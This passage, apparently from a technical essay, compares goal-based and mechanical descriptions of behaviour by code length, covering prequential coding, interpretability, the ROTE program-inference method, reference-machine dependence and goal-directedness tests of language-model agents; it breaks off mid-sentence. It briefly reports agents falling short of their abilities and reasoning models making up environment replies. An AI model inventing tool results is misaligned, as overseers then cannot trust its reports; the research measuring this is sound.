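The device mixture in the maze already works like this, because it predicts each reaction from earlier ones in the same context. If a system reacts in the same way ten times in one context, the reactions take 2 bits, 1.32 bits, 1 bit and so on, or 8.2 bits in total. After the tenth, the mixture gives this reaction a probability of 11/14. Using that probability from the start would have taken only 3.5 bits. The other 4.7 bits are the *regret*, the extra length needed because the mixture had to learn the reaction. *A Compression Perspective on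 Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the regret as the area between a network's learning curve and the curve's final level, and treats this area as the description length of the final model.

Prequential coding can give a much shorter description than listing a network's weights. Blier and Ollivier compared codes for the labels of MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Guessing the labels takes 199,000 bits. Listing a network's weights takes over 8.6 million, and even networks that engineers had compressed for storage took over 400,000. The best prequential code took 4,100 bits, with a network that went on to classify 99.5 percent of new images correctly. Whether a neural network describes the labels more briefly than guessing therefore depends on the code used.

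Memorising also doesn't shorten a prequential code. A large network can learn randomly assigned labels perfectly, but the sender has to encode each label before the network trains on it, when the network can predict it no better than chance.

Researchers have been less sure that the regret measures the length of the trained model, since the message encodes only labels, not weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction as a crude estimate of that length and says that it is not rigorous. Yang and colleagues have since partly justified the estimate. They proved that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the average regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters, in a code suited to the parameters that this training procedure tends to produce. The regret can therefore overstate the length of such a model, but on average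 it doesn't understate it.

We also have to count the length of the learning algorithm. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that the total doesn't limit how complex the data can be unless it includes this length. For a network that starts from random weights, the algorithm is a fairly short training script. If the imitator is a pretrained language model, however, its weights are part of the learner, so we are back to counting hundreds of billions of bits. These bits cancel only if the intentional description uses the same language model, for example to work out what someone with a given goal would do.

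This accounting works for both goals and mechanisms. The probability that a Bayesian mixture gives to a whole sequence is the product of its successive predictions, so Orseau and colleagues' code lengths for agents and devices are already prequential. We could add a trained imitator as another device. But a network starting from scratch would learn very little from a record of 300 moves, and its code would probably be about as long as the plain list. A goal-based description shorter than this code would only show that the goal predicts better than a slow learner, which a simple reflex might also do.

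### Explanations of a network's insides

Interpretability researchers look for mechanisms much shorter than the weights by working out what the parts of a network do. Some now use description length to define a good explanation of this kind. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the two-part code, with the network's function as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. The second part is then the number of bits needed to correct the explanation where it differs from the network. Because they know the network exactly, with no noise to allow for, they set a maximum error and look for the shortest explanation within it, rather than minimising the total length of the two parts. They also require each part of the explanation to match the corresponding part of the network. This is stricter than comparing descriptions of behaviour,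 which only requires a mechanism to give the right outputs.

In their account, the length of an explanation has an objective part and a subjective part. The objective part is the number of bits needed to describe the network's components and how they connect. The subjective part is the number of bits needed to relate those components to ideas the reader already has. Breaking a network into simpler pieces shortens the explanation only if it saves more bits on the description than it adds to the interpretation. If a new breakdown saves 1,000 bits on components and connections but its pieces take 1,200 more bits to interpret, the explanation is 200 bits longer.

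Gauderis and colleagues have no general way to measure the subjective part, so they use a code that gives short descriptions to structures people are likely to understand, such as sparse ones. Their guarantee that compression improves an explanation then holds only if the code ranks structures by how easily people understand them, which seems to me the hard part of the problem.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a real but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter on any given input. Listing those few pieces gives a short description of the model's behaviour on that input. But they warn that a short description of the parameters in use is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation. They write that a principled, general-purpose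 measure of computational simplicity is still missing.

Bushnaq and colleagues also describe how a decomposition can fit perfectly and explain nothing. For each text in the training data, someone could make up a separate piece that reproduces the model's output on that text. The result would be a lookup table, unrelated to how the model works and useless for new texts. To exclude such cases, they require that removing any combination of the pieces that don't matter on an input leaves the output nearly unchanged. Their own decomposition meets this requirement only in part. The output diverged from the original by 0.83 after a 20-step search for the most damaging combination, and by 40.2 after 320 steps.

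Their diagrams of how information flows between pieces can't yet serve as the mechanical description in our comparison. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the model's output from a diagram without also running the model. A diagram alone therefore doesn't give probabilities for the next action, which we need to calculate L(D|H).

Several mechanisms can also fit the same network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that the features researchers extract from a network are only one possible way to decompose it. Removing a component can show that it matters, but several accounts of what it does may fit the result, partly because later components can compensate for the loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that even the choice of neurons, features or circuits as the units of explanation is a hypothesis to test. Armstrong and Mindermann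 found a similar problem with goals, since many pairs of planner and goal produce the same behaviour.

This matters less when we only want the shortest description, since we can use whichever mechanical description is shortest. But the shortest one anyone has found only sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible one. A description in terms of goals may be shorter than every known mechanical description and still be longer than one nobody has thought of.

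### Inferring programs from behaviour

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing goals and mechanisms directly, in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. They suspected that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing, so an observer can predict it without working out what anyone wants. Their method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), looks for such a script, written as a short Python program.

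ROTE gives a language model a record of what an agent observed and did, and asks it for up to 30 programs that might have produced the actions. The prompt tells the model to assume that the agent moves between a limited number of internal states, even if the agent is planning. Each program outputs one action at each step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, much as Orseau and colleagues do for their agents. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, with a prior based on the probability the language model assigned to each program's text. It can also generate new programs to replace those that fit badly. To predict the next action, it runs the most probable programs and averages their predictions.

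Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with three other methods. The intentional one was *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to propose an agent's possible goals and beliefs, then uses inverse planning to find which of them best explain the actions. If the answer remains uncertain, it adds further mental variables or earlier timesteps. The second method, *behaviour cloning*, trains a neural network to imitate recorded actions. The simplest method asked a language model directly what the agent would do next.

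The first setting was Construction, a grid with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent can move in four directions, stay put, or pick up and drop blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripts for it, including the row-by-row sweep described above, and recorded 100 runs of each. They also asked ten people to act out the same ten behaviours without seeing the code. The second setting was Partnr, a simulated home in which agents built on language models do chores such as clearing toys from a bedroom. The task in Partnr was to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

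The table gives each method's best accuracy across three language models. The last row gives the accuracy expected from uniform guessing, which I calculated.

| Method | Scripted agents, up to ten steps ahead | People, up to ten steps ahead | Language model agents in Partnr, next tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Direct prompting | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |
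| Guessing | 17% | 17% | 5% |

Jha and colleagues report behaviour cloning only in charts, where ROTE did significantly better in all three cases.

ROTE clearly predicts better than the alternatives, but the result for AutoToM is hardly a test of intentional description. AutoToM's best accuracy is close to guessing in every column. With the other two language models it scored exactly zero on all three datasets, which is much worse than guessing and suggests that it wasn't producing usable answers. It can work elsewhere, since Zhang and colleagues found that it outperformed other methods on five benchmarks of reasoning about minds. The experiment shows that this way of inferring goals failed with these small models, but not how well a working method would have done.

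Jha and colleagues also asked people to make the same predictions, which gives a better clue. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as the people, although they had first watched three other runs by the same agent and ROTE had not. ROTE did better on repetitive behaviour, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". People did better when the agent was moving all the pink blocks to a corner or patrolling clockwise. The results for repetitive behaviour and for moving blocks are what we would expect if people were using goals where goals help. The patrol result doesn't fit, and Jha and colleagues say that the distinction doesn't explain all of the variation.

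### Transfer and structure

The main practical reason for wanting to know a system's goal was to predict its behaviour in untested situations. Programs can do this too. Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour in one grid, then moved the agent to a different grid and had ROTE predict its next ten actions without revising its programs. Accuracy fell, but ROTE still did significantly better than every other method. A program such as "follow the wall anticlockwise" works on any map, whereas a lookup table of cells would have been useless on the new one. So predicting behaviour successfully in a new environment is not in itself evidence for a goal.

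Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the programs had to be finite-state machines. In the light condition, which they used for their main results, the prompt only suggested this structure. In the moderate condition, it defined the states explicitly but left the rest of the code open. In the severe condition, the language model had to write out a state machine first and then turn it into code. For scripted agents and for people, accuracy differed by less than five percentage points between the conditions. In Partnr, it fell from 54 percent in the light condition to 47 percent in the moderate and 44 percent in the severe.

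This would make sense if agents that pursue goals in a partly hidden world are hard to capture with a fixed set of states. Jha and colleagues suggest that reasoning about intentions and beliefs might work best there. But those figures come from one language model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. With Llama-3.1-8B, the severe condition was the most accurate in Partnr, at 51 percent against 44 for the light one. The standard errors for Llama are around seven points, too large for this difference to show a real reversal, but it makes the finding less certain.

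### What the programs contain

ROTE's programs are not necessarily mechanical descriptions. Three of the ten scripts use A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths. One of them finds a path to a green block, picks the block up, and then finds a path to an empty corner. If ROTE recovered this script exactly, the resulting Python program would contain a goal and a planner. Comparing goals with mechanisms would require sorting the inferred programs by whether they search for a way to reach a target, then adding up the probability of each group. Jha and colleagues don't report this.

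The language models they used were also small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters. They expect stronger models may be needed to match people on every task, and these might help AutoToM even more than they help ROTE, given how badly AutoToM did.

Finally, two methods with the same accuracy can have different code lengths. Suppose a method picks the right one of 19 tools 54 percent of the time. If it gives its choice a probability of 0.54 and spreads the rest evenly over the other tools, each action takes about 2.9 bits, compared with 4.2 for guessing. If it is overconfident and uses 0.99 instead, its accuracy is the same but each action takes about 5.0 bits, which is worse than guessing.

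The programs were also long, averaging roughly 4,000 characters, or 32,000 bits in a plain text encoding. At a saving of 1.3 bits per action, a program would need about 24,000 actions to offset its own length. Even if Python were compressed to one bit per character, it would need about 3,000, and ROTE typically had about 20 to work from in Construction. A plain list of the actions would have been far shorter than any of these programs under the two-part code.

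Jha and colleagues found that accuracy rose as programs got shorter, and they link this to Occam's razor. However, the average length fell by only a few percent, and only as ROTE generated more candidate programs. Having more programs to choose from could explain both trends.

A prequential score would avoid most of these difficulties. ROTE already assigns a probability to each possible next action before the action is observed, so adding up −log2 p for the observed actions over a run would give its code length, not counting the language model that writes the programs. Scoring a working method of inferring goals in the same way, with the same language model, would put both kinds of description on one scale.

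## How the verdict depends on the reference machine

The length of each description depends on the language it is written in, which is called the reference machine. The same program takes a different number of bits in Python than in machine code, and a planner is very short in a language that has a command for planning. Changing the reference machine can therefore change whether the goal or the mechanism gives the shorter description.

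### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

A *universal machine* is a computer that can run the programs of any other computer if we first give it a suitable interpreter. On a universal machine U, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or the length of its shortest program, is

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. *Solomonoff's prior* counts every program that works, and gives more weight to shorter ones. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write it as

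M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. M(x) is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x if we feed it coin tosses.

Suppose an interpreter of a bits lets U run programs written for another machine, V. Putting this interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a. Likewise, K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b if an interpreter of b bits lets V run U's programs. This is the *invariance theorem*. Since a and b don't depend on x, changing the machine changes every length by at most a constant, and every probability M(x) by at most a constant factor.

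The constant can be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller imagines tossing a coin a million times and calling the result s. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program for s is almost certainly about a million bits long. He then defines a second machine that prints s if its program is "0". If the program begins with "1", the machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, and no string needs a program more than one bit longer than on the ordinary machine. But the shortest program for s is now one bit long, and the probability of s rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) to over a half.

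People who use Solomonoff's prior for prediction can tolerate its dependence on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of errors it makes on a computable sequence without randomness is bounded, and that changing the machine changes the bound only by a constant. The constant hardly matters if the record is long enough.

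### Why more data may not settle the question

If any program counts as a mechanism and any computable utility function counts as a goal, the two descriptions differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, as we saw with Kosoy's measure. Deriving the limits on this difference shows what they depend on. The derivation extends a remark by Orseau and colleagues, who state only the first half of the argument.

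Let L_G(D) be the length of the shortest intentional description of a record D, and L_M(D) the length of the shortest mechanical one. Assume that, as in the maze, L_G(D) does not include the length of the planner.

Putting a planner in front of the shortest intentional description turns it into a program, so

L_M(D) ≤ L_G(D) + c1,

where c1 is about the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues make this point when they say that under Solomonoff's prior the devices include an "interpreter" for all agents.

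In the other direction, a goal can copy the shortest mechanical description, so

L_G(D) ≤ L_M(D) + c2,

where c2 is the length of the instruction "reward whatever this program does". If the program gives only probabilities, the goal must also contain the corrections that single out the actual actions. Filan and colleagues construct a decoder that does this kind of work, and show that its shortest input for a string is at most two bits longer than −log2 of the string's probability. (The bound also requires a class that includes agents who never make mistakes. Averaging over all error rates, as in the maze, adds log2(T + 1) bits after T actions, or ten bits after 1,023.)

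Together, the two bounds give

−c2 ≤ L_M(D) − L_G(D) ≤ c1.

Since the difference in length is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the odds have limits too. If c1 and c2 are both ten bits, the odds can never exceed 1,024 to 1 in either direction, even after a billion actions. Orseau and colleagues note that with Solomonoff's prior the observer's initial bias soon vanishes as evidence comes in. This is true of predictions of the next action but not of the odds between the two classes, because both classes soon make nearly the same predictions and further actions favour neither. The remaining difference in length is about as large as the constants introduced by the choice of machine, so another machine can reverse its sign.

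The first bound requires a planner that a computer can run, so the later version of Kosoy's measure escapes it.

### One goal, one table and two machines

Suppose that a ten-bit goal and a 48-bit table of reflexes both predict every action of a system, and that we count the planner as part of the intentional description. Including the planner adds five bits on a machine with planning built in, but 400 bits on a machine with only basic instructions, where the planner has to be described in full.

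| | Planning built in | Basic instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and planner | 15 bits | 410 bits |
| Table | 48 bits | 48 bits |
| Shorter description | Goal, by 33 bits | Table, by 362 bits |
| Shortest description if any program counts as a mechanism | 15 bits | 48 bits |
| Shortest description if any utility function counts as a goal | 15 bits | 58 bits |

For the same system and behaviour, the odds favour the goal by 8.6 billion to 1 on the first machine but overwhelmingly favour the table on the second.

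The last two rows give the results without the restrictions. On the first machine, "run the planner on this goal" is now a mechanical description too, so the goal's lead of 33 bits disappears. On the second, a goal can copy the table using a ten-bit planner, so the table's lead falls from 362 bits to ten.

The verdict also depends on whether the goal description's length includes the planner. If it doesn't, the goal description takes ten bits on both machines, which is five bits shorter than the shortest program on the first machine and 38 bits shorter on the second. If it does, the shortest program in an unrestricted class can never be longer than the goal description by more than the few bits needed to join the planner to the goal, so the goal description could hardly ever be shorter.

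A ban on programs that contain planners would be hard to enforce, because a programmer can write the same calculation in many ways that nobody would recognise as planning. Banning every program with the same outputs would leave no mechanical description of the behaviour.

### Goals that refer only to states

A goal can reproduce any program's behaviour only if it can reward actions directly. Suppose instead that utility depends only on a system's location, and consider a triangle that moves clockwise around four cells, from A to B to C to D and back to A. At A it moves to B when it could have moved to D, and at C it moves to D when it could have moved to B. If both moves are best, the first implies that entering B is worth at least as much as entering D, and the second implies the reverse, so the two are worth the same. The same reasoning applies to A and C. Every step is therefore a tie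 between at least two moves, and the goal cannot predict the direction.

The intentional description then needs at least one bit per step, or at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 steps, while a table of reflexes describes the whole run in 48 bits. The second bound therefore fails, and the mechanistic description's advantage in length can grow without limit. The first bound still holds, because a program can contain a planner whatever its goals are about. So if any program counts as a mechanism, we could find overwhelming evidence for a mechanism, but the intentional description could never be shorter by more than about the length of the planner.

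This depends on what we include in the state. If the state includes the triangle's last move, as the contexts of the maze devices do, a utility function can again reward clockwise moves, and the second bound holds again.

### Small classes

The practical tests avoid the bounds by restricting both the goals and the mechanisms allowed. None of the four balloon goals can copy a reflex, and a device that detects one cell and remembers one move is too simple to contain a planner, so the difference in length can keep growing. If a goal takes 0.37 bits per action and the best available reflexes take one bit, the goal saves 0.63 bits per action. These savings would offset even a 400-bit planner after about 635 actions, so with enough data the choice of reference machine doesn't affect the verdict.

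But then the result depends on which restrictions someone chooses. The same problem arises when researchers try to predict behaviour from beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a single number for a language model's degree of belief to predict its answers to many questions about a case. They note that one real number can in principle encode any behaviour if the functions linking it to the answers are flexible enough. For yes-or-no decisions they therefore use a simple logistic curve, so that the probability of an action can only rise or only fall as the belief gets stronger.

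They also tested whether this restriction mattered. Neither a more flexible curve nor a belief made of two numbers detectably improved prediction. This check is sensible and could be applied to other measures too. If a result still holds when the classes are moderately enlarged, it probably doesn't depend on their exact boundaries.

### Charging for computation time

Another approach is to keep the classes large but charge programs for their running time. One way is to replace the length of a program by its length plus the logarithm of the time t(p, x) that it takes:

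Kt(x) = min { |p| + log2 t(p, x) }.

Doubling the running time t(p, x) then adds one bit. The corresponding *speed prior* of Filan and colleagues gives each program p the weight 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

When the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time is added to its length, planning can add many bits to a mechanistic description. A planner that looks n moves ahead by trying every sequence of four possible actions has to examine 4^n sequences, which adds 2n bits, or 40 bits for 20 moves. The length of the planner therefore no longer limits how much shorter a goal description can be than a mechanistic one, because the mechanistic total also includes the time taken to run the planner. This seems right for Dennett's chess players in the Game of Life, where most of the saving was in calculation.

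Penalising computation time only works if the intentional description is exempt from the penalty for the same calculation. If both descriptions are penalised, the planner takes equally long in each, and the first bound returns. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agents use the Bellman equation, the standard method for calculating the value of each action, "for free". They recognise that this creates the opposite problem, because if a goal can copy any device, the copy avoids the time penalty and everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving each utility function u the weight 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)), where ℓ(u) is its length, so that each bit of a goal counts twice.

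The effect of doubling a goal's length depends on which speed prior we use. Take a 48-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps, and a goal that copies it in 53 bits. Under the prior above, the program counts as 58 bits, so the copy is five bits shorter. Doubling brings the copy to 106 bits, which makes it 48 bits longer than the program. But Filan and colleagues show that the original speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, is equivalent up to a constant factor to the weight 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x). Under that prior the program counts as 106 bits, so the copy would be 53 bits shorter without doubling, and doubling makes the two equal. Doubling is therefore about right for Schmidhuber's prior and too large a penalty under the other. It also applies to goals that copy nothing, so a real goal that takes 100 bits to state would have to save 200.

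Penalising both sides for running time doesn't get rid of copied goals either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix. A simple planner has to run the copied program once for every possible action to see which one earns the point. But a planner that can read the goal's source code can find the copied program, extract it and run it once. The planner and goal together then take only slightly longer than the program alone.

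The penalty for running time doesn't remove the dependence on the machine either. Universal machines can simulate each other with a polynomial increase in running time. If one machine needs t² steps where another needs t, a time penalty of 40 bits becomes 80. Program lengths differ between machines by at most a constant, but time penalties can differ by a multiple, so in this respect the dependence gets worse. Filan and colleagues fix a reference machine. They also show that their prior is computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but not in polynomial time, so it has little practical use.

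### The observer's own language

We could also accept that the verdict depends on the reference machine and use the observer's own language. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that reflects the observer's computing power and background knowledge. People are good at guessing what someone would do to get what she wants, so for them the planner adds almost nothing to the description's length, and the first column of the table applies. An observer with a fast simulator who is bad at planning would use something closer to the second column.

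This gives a definite answer for each observer, but two observers can still disagree. If translating between their languages takes *a* bits one way and *b* bits the other, the difference L_M(D) − L_G(D) can change by at most *a* + *b*. If the lead is larger than that, both observers reach the same verdict. A lead of 33 bits is usually too small to guarantee this, because interpreters for practical programming languages take thousands of bits.

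Assessors of an AI system could agree on a language such as Python with a standard set of libraries, which would make their results reproducible. However, they would have to decide whether the libraries include a planner, and in our example that decision alone determines whether the goal or the mechanism gives the shorter description.

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study agents that exist as patterns inside a computationally universal environment, such as the Game of Life. They use the environment itself as the reference machine, so the machine belongs to neither observer. They measure how well an agent keeps adapting and don't compare goals with mechanisms. If we used their machine for that comparison, planners would probably become very long, since even a basic computer in Life takes a huge pattern of cells. Their choice is less arbitrary than picking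 a programming language, but it would strongly favour mechanisms.

### Looking for a natural machine

Müller tried to find out whether some machines are more natural than others. Nearly everyone would say his second machine, which has a million random bits built in, is worse than the ordinary one. He proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The second machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single "1", while the ordinary one has to read about a million bits to imitate the second.

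He therefore imagined a random walk between machines. We start with any universal machine and feed it random bits. After each bit, it handles the remaining bits as some machine would handle a fresh input, and the walk moves to that machine. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time spent at each machine would be a natural probability for that machine. We could then use these probabilities to average the length of a description over all machines, and the starting machine wouldn't matter.

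Unfortunately, the walk doesn't settle into a stable pattern. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines, each more likely than the last to lead to the next, so the walk may enter the chain and never come back. Some smaller sets of machines do have a stable pattern, but the same set with its outputs relabelled has one too, and nothing makes one labelling more natural than another.

He argues more broadly that no other method could succeed completely. For instance, we could describe the state of a gas by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first. Each order gives the same state a different string, and possibly a different complexity. Similarly, we could relabel policies so that one with a short planner-based program swaps labels with one that needs a long table, and each would then be as complex as the other was before. I find this argument against a unique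 answer convincing, but it doesn't show that all machines are equally reasonable.

### How badly a machine can mislead

Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky choice of universal machine can keep AIXI from exploring. AIXI is a theoretical agent that chooses its actions to maximise expected reward, using a version of Solomonoff's prior over all computable environments. For any computable policy, they construct a universal machine that gives a weight of one half to an environment where any departure from the policy means no reward ever again. On this machine, AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. It never learns that departing is safe, because this environment looks exactly like the ordinary world until the agent departs.

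The result also undermines Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives more weight to simple ones. A policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum on some reference machines, and AIXI scores close to zero on others.

On this machine, the belief in hell takes only one bit to state, which is worrying for our comparison. The similar belief in doom described by McGregor and colleagues seemed harmless because stating it took about as many bits as stating the policy itself. With the one-bit belief, a system that always turns right would have a very short intentional description. Its mechanical description would also become short, since a small program could recover the policy by checking which actions lead to hell. The two bounds still hold, but both lengths now reflect what someone built into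 the machine.

One safeguard is to allow only machines that can imitate an ordinary machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters. Leike and Hutter reply that we would still have to choose the ordinary machine. Their own example also shows that the safeguard is weak. The misleading machine can make AIXI follow the policy whenever AIXI expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, yet it needs only ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. The ordinary machine also needs only a short interpreter to imitate the misleading one if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

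Their result is less worrying for observers than for agents. AIXI stays wrong because its prior keeps it from trying anything else. An observer who only predicts a system's actions sees those actions whatever she believes, so with restricted classes the evidence eventually outweighs a bad prior. With unrestricted classes it may not, because of the two bounds.

### Is a relative answer good enough?

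Some researchers think we should stop looking for an answer that doesn't depend on such choices. Orseau and colleagues call theirs a relative definition of agency. Abel and colleagues, who also consider agency relative, divide a reference frame into four commitments:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
- a set of causal variables, which determines whether the system is the source of its actions
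- a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones
- a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

Where we draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings can by itself change a code length. Abel and colleagues mention a learning program that uses a pseudo-random number generator, which we could count as part of the program or as part of its surroundings. If we count it as part of the program and know its starting value, the program's "random" choices are predictable and take no bits to encode. If we count it as part of the surroundings and can't observe it, each choice takes bits.

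The reference machine belongs under the third commitment. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat, which always sets the room to 20 degrees, can be said to want 20 degrees, and that a rock might want to convince everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to dismiss such goals, and they regard the choice of principle as arbitrary. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

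They also leave open how to choose a frame. One of their suggestions is to follow Dennett and prefer the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. This might help us choose a boundary or a set of variables, but we can't use it to choose the reference machine. A goal that copies the behaviour predicts it perfectly unless we also count description length, which we can't measure until we have chosen a machine.

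"Arbitrary" also seems too strong. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but physicists can convert it exactly from one frame to another. The invariance theorem is much weaker than such a conversion, since it only limits how much description lengths can differ between two machines. That limit is still enough to make Dennett's test for a real pattern fairly objective. If a description saves 1.6 bits per action compared with a plain list, it saves 1,600 bits after 1,000 actions, and with enough data the saving exceeds any constant. Observers with different machines will therefore eventually agree that the behaviour has a pattern, but with unrestricted classes they may never agree on whether to call it a goal or a mechanism.

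This dependence is acceptable to someone who only wants to predict a system, since she can use whichever description is easier for her. But a regulator who treats goal-directed systems differently needs two assessors to reach the same verdict, and Oesterheld's project of adding up the preferences of everything that exists would give different totals in different languages. Both uses require a convention for the two classes as well as the language, agreed before anyone looks at the data.

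Each measure needs a different convention. In ROTE, for example, a language model serves as the reference machine. A program is "short" if the model assigns its text a high probability, so using a different model can change every length. Jha and colleagues use ROTE only to predict actions, without inferring beliefs or goals, so they compare its programs with each other and not with a separate class of goals.

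| Measure | Goals or beliefs considered | What they compete with | What determines the cost of a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and device mixtures in the maze | Four balloons | Reflexes in 24 contexts | Weights chosen by hand; the planner is free |
| Agent and device mixtures with universal classes | All computable utility functions | All computable devices | The reference machine and any charge for time |
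| MEG | A chosen utility function, class of utility functions or set of target variables | Uniform guessing among the listed actions | Nothing; a goal of any length is free |
| Kosoy's measure | All utility functions and beliefs | Every policy that does at least as well | The reference machine and the prices of time and memory |
| ROTE | None separately, though a program may contain a goal | Other programs | The language model that writes the programs |
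| Latent-belief models | One number per case | More flexible models of the same kind | No charge for length; simple link functions limit what the number can encode |

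## Tests of goal pursuit in language model agents

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a MEG score, a comparison of agent and device mixtures, or a total code length for a language model agent. Researchers have instead measured how fully such agents use their abilities, how often they take the best step towards a goal, and whether their mistakes are consistent. Some of these results can be converted roughly into the number of bits that a stated goal saves in describing an agent's actions. But none of the studies scored a mechanical description of the same actions for comparison.

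### Ability and effort

An agent that builds a poor tower of blocks may be bad at building towers, or it may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues try to separate these cases. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀]),

where E[R] is the agent's average score, E[R₀] is the average score of random actions, and E[R_c] is the best average score that an agent with the same capabilities c could get. A GD of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its capabilities, even if it does the task badly, and a GD of 0 means that it does no better than chance.

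The difficult part is estimating E[R_c]. In the Information Gathering task, the agent has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to stack two of them into the tallest possible tower. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error of about 10 percent. In a separate test, the same model only has to estimate the height of one block, and Everitt and colleagues record how far off it is. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of this size on every block and stacks the two that seem tallest. The average height of its towers is their estimate of E[R_c].

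Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. A random pair averages 15 cm, and the best pair reaches 17 cm. If the simulated agent averages 16.8 cm and the real one 16.2 cm, the real agent's goal-directedness (GD) is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

The other tasks work the same way but have more subtasks. In Cognitive Effort, the agent knows the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces 20 percent of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The Combined task adds the noisy measurements.

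Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. They give the scores only in charts. Most models scored below 1 for goal-directedness (GD), especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and remarked that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor tower without doing so.

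Single readings are unreliable. If two blocks are 8 and 7 cm high, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 17 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when four readings of each are averaged.

Longer conversations don't seem to explain most of the shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the measure captures a stable property of a model.

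The method assumes that a model makes a full effort on the short subtasks, and it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model that takes few measurements may be pursuing brevity well. They tried some reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies, and nobody appears to have repeated the tests on later models. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

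GD doesn't measure how well the goal predicts an agent's actions. Four blocks allow six different two-block towers, so identifying the one an agent picks takes 2.58 bits if all six are treated as equally likely. Suppose agent A picks the highest tower half the time and can't measure the blocks well enough to do better, while agent B picks it 90 percent of the time but could do so every time. If only the highest tower counts as a success, A has a GD of 1 and B has a GD of 0.88. But if each agent's mistakes are spread evenly over the other five towers, predicting from the goal saves 0.42 bits per choice for A and 1.88 for B.

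Everitt and colleagues compare only the average tower heights, but the simulation could also provide a proper code length. An agent with a known goal and known measurement errors gives a probability p to every possible tower, and the code length is the sum of −log2 p over the towers that the real model built.

### Finding a way through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can get us closer to a code length, because it compares single moves with the best ones. It tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grids drawn as text. The model sees the whole grid and has to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, moving up, down, left or right. The grids have five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, from 0 (open) to 1 (a maze without loops). Each combination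 of size and density has ten grids, and the model runs ten times on each grid, for 3,000 runs in all. A standard search algorithm finds the optimal moves.

Arghal and colleagues had also planned to use grids covered in fog, where the agent has to explore. But GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and walking into walls. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, didn't hit walls but also backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. They dropped these grids because they couldn't tell whether the agent lacked the ability to reach the goal or was pursuing it poorly. Everitt and colleagues try to solve this problem by testing abilities separately.

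Arghal and colleagues report accuracy, the share of moves that are optimal. If only one move is best and mistakes are spread evenly over the other three, an accuracy of p gives an average code length of

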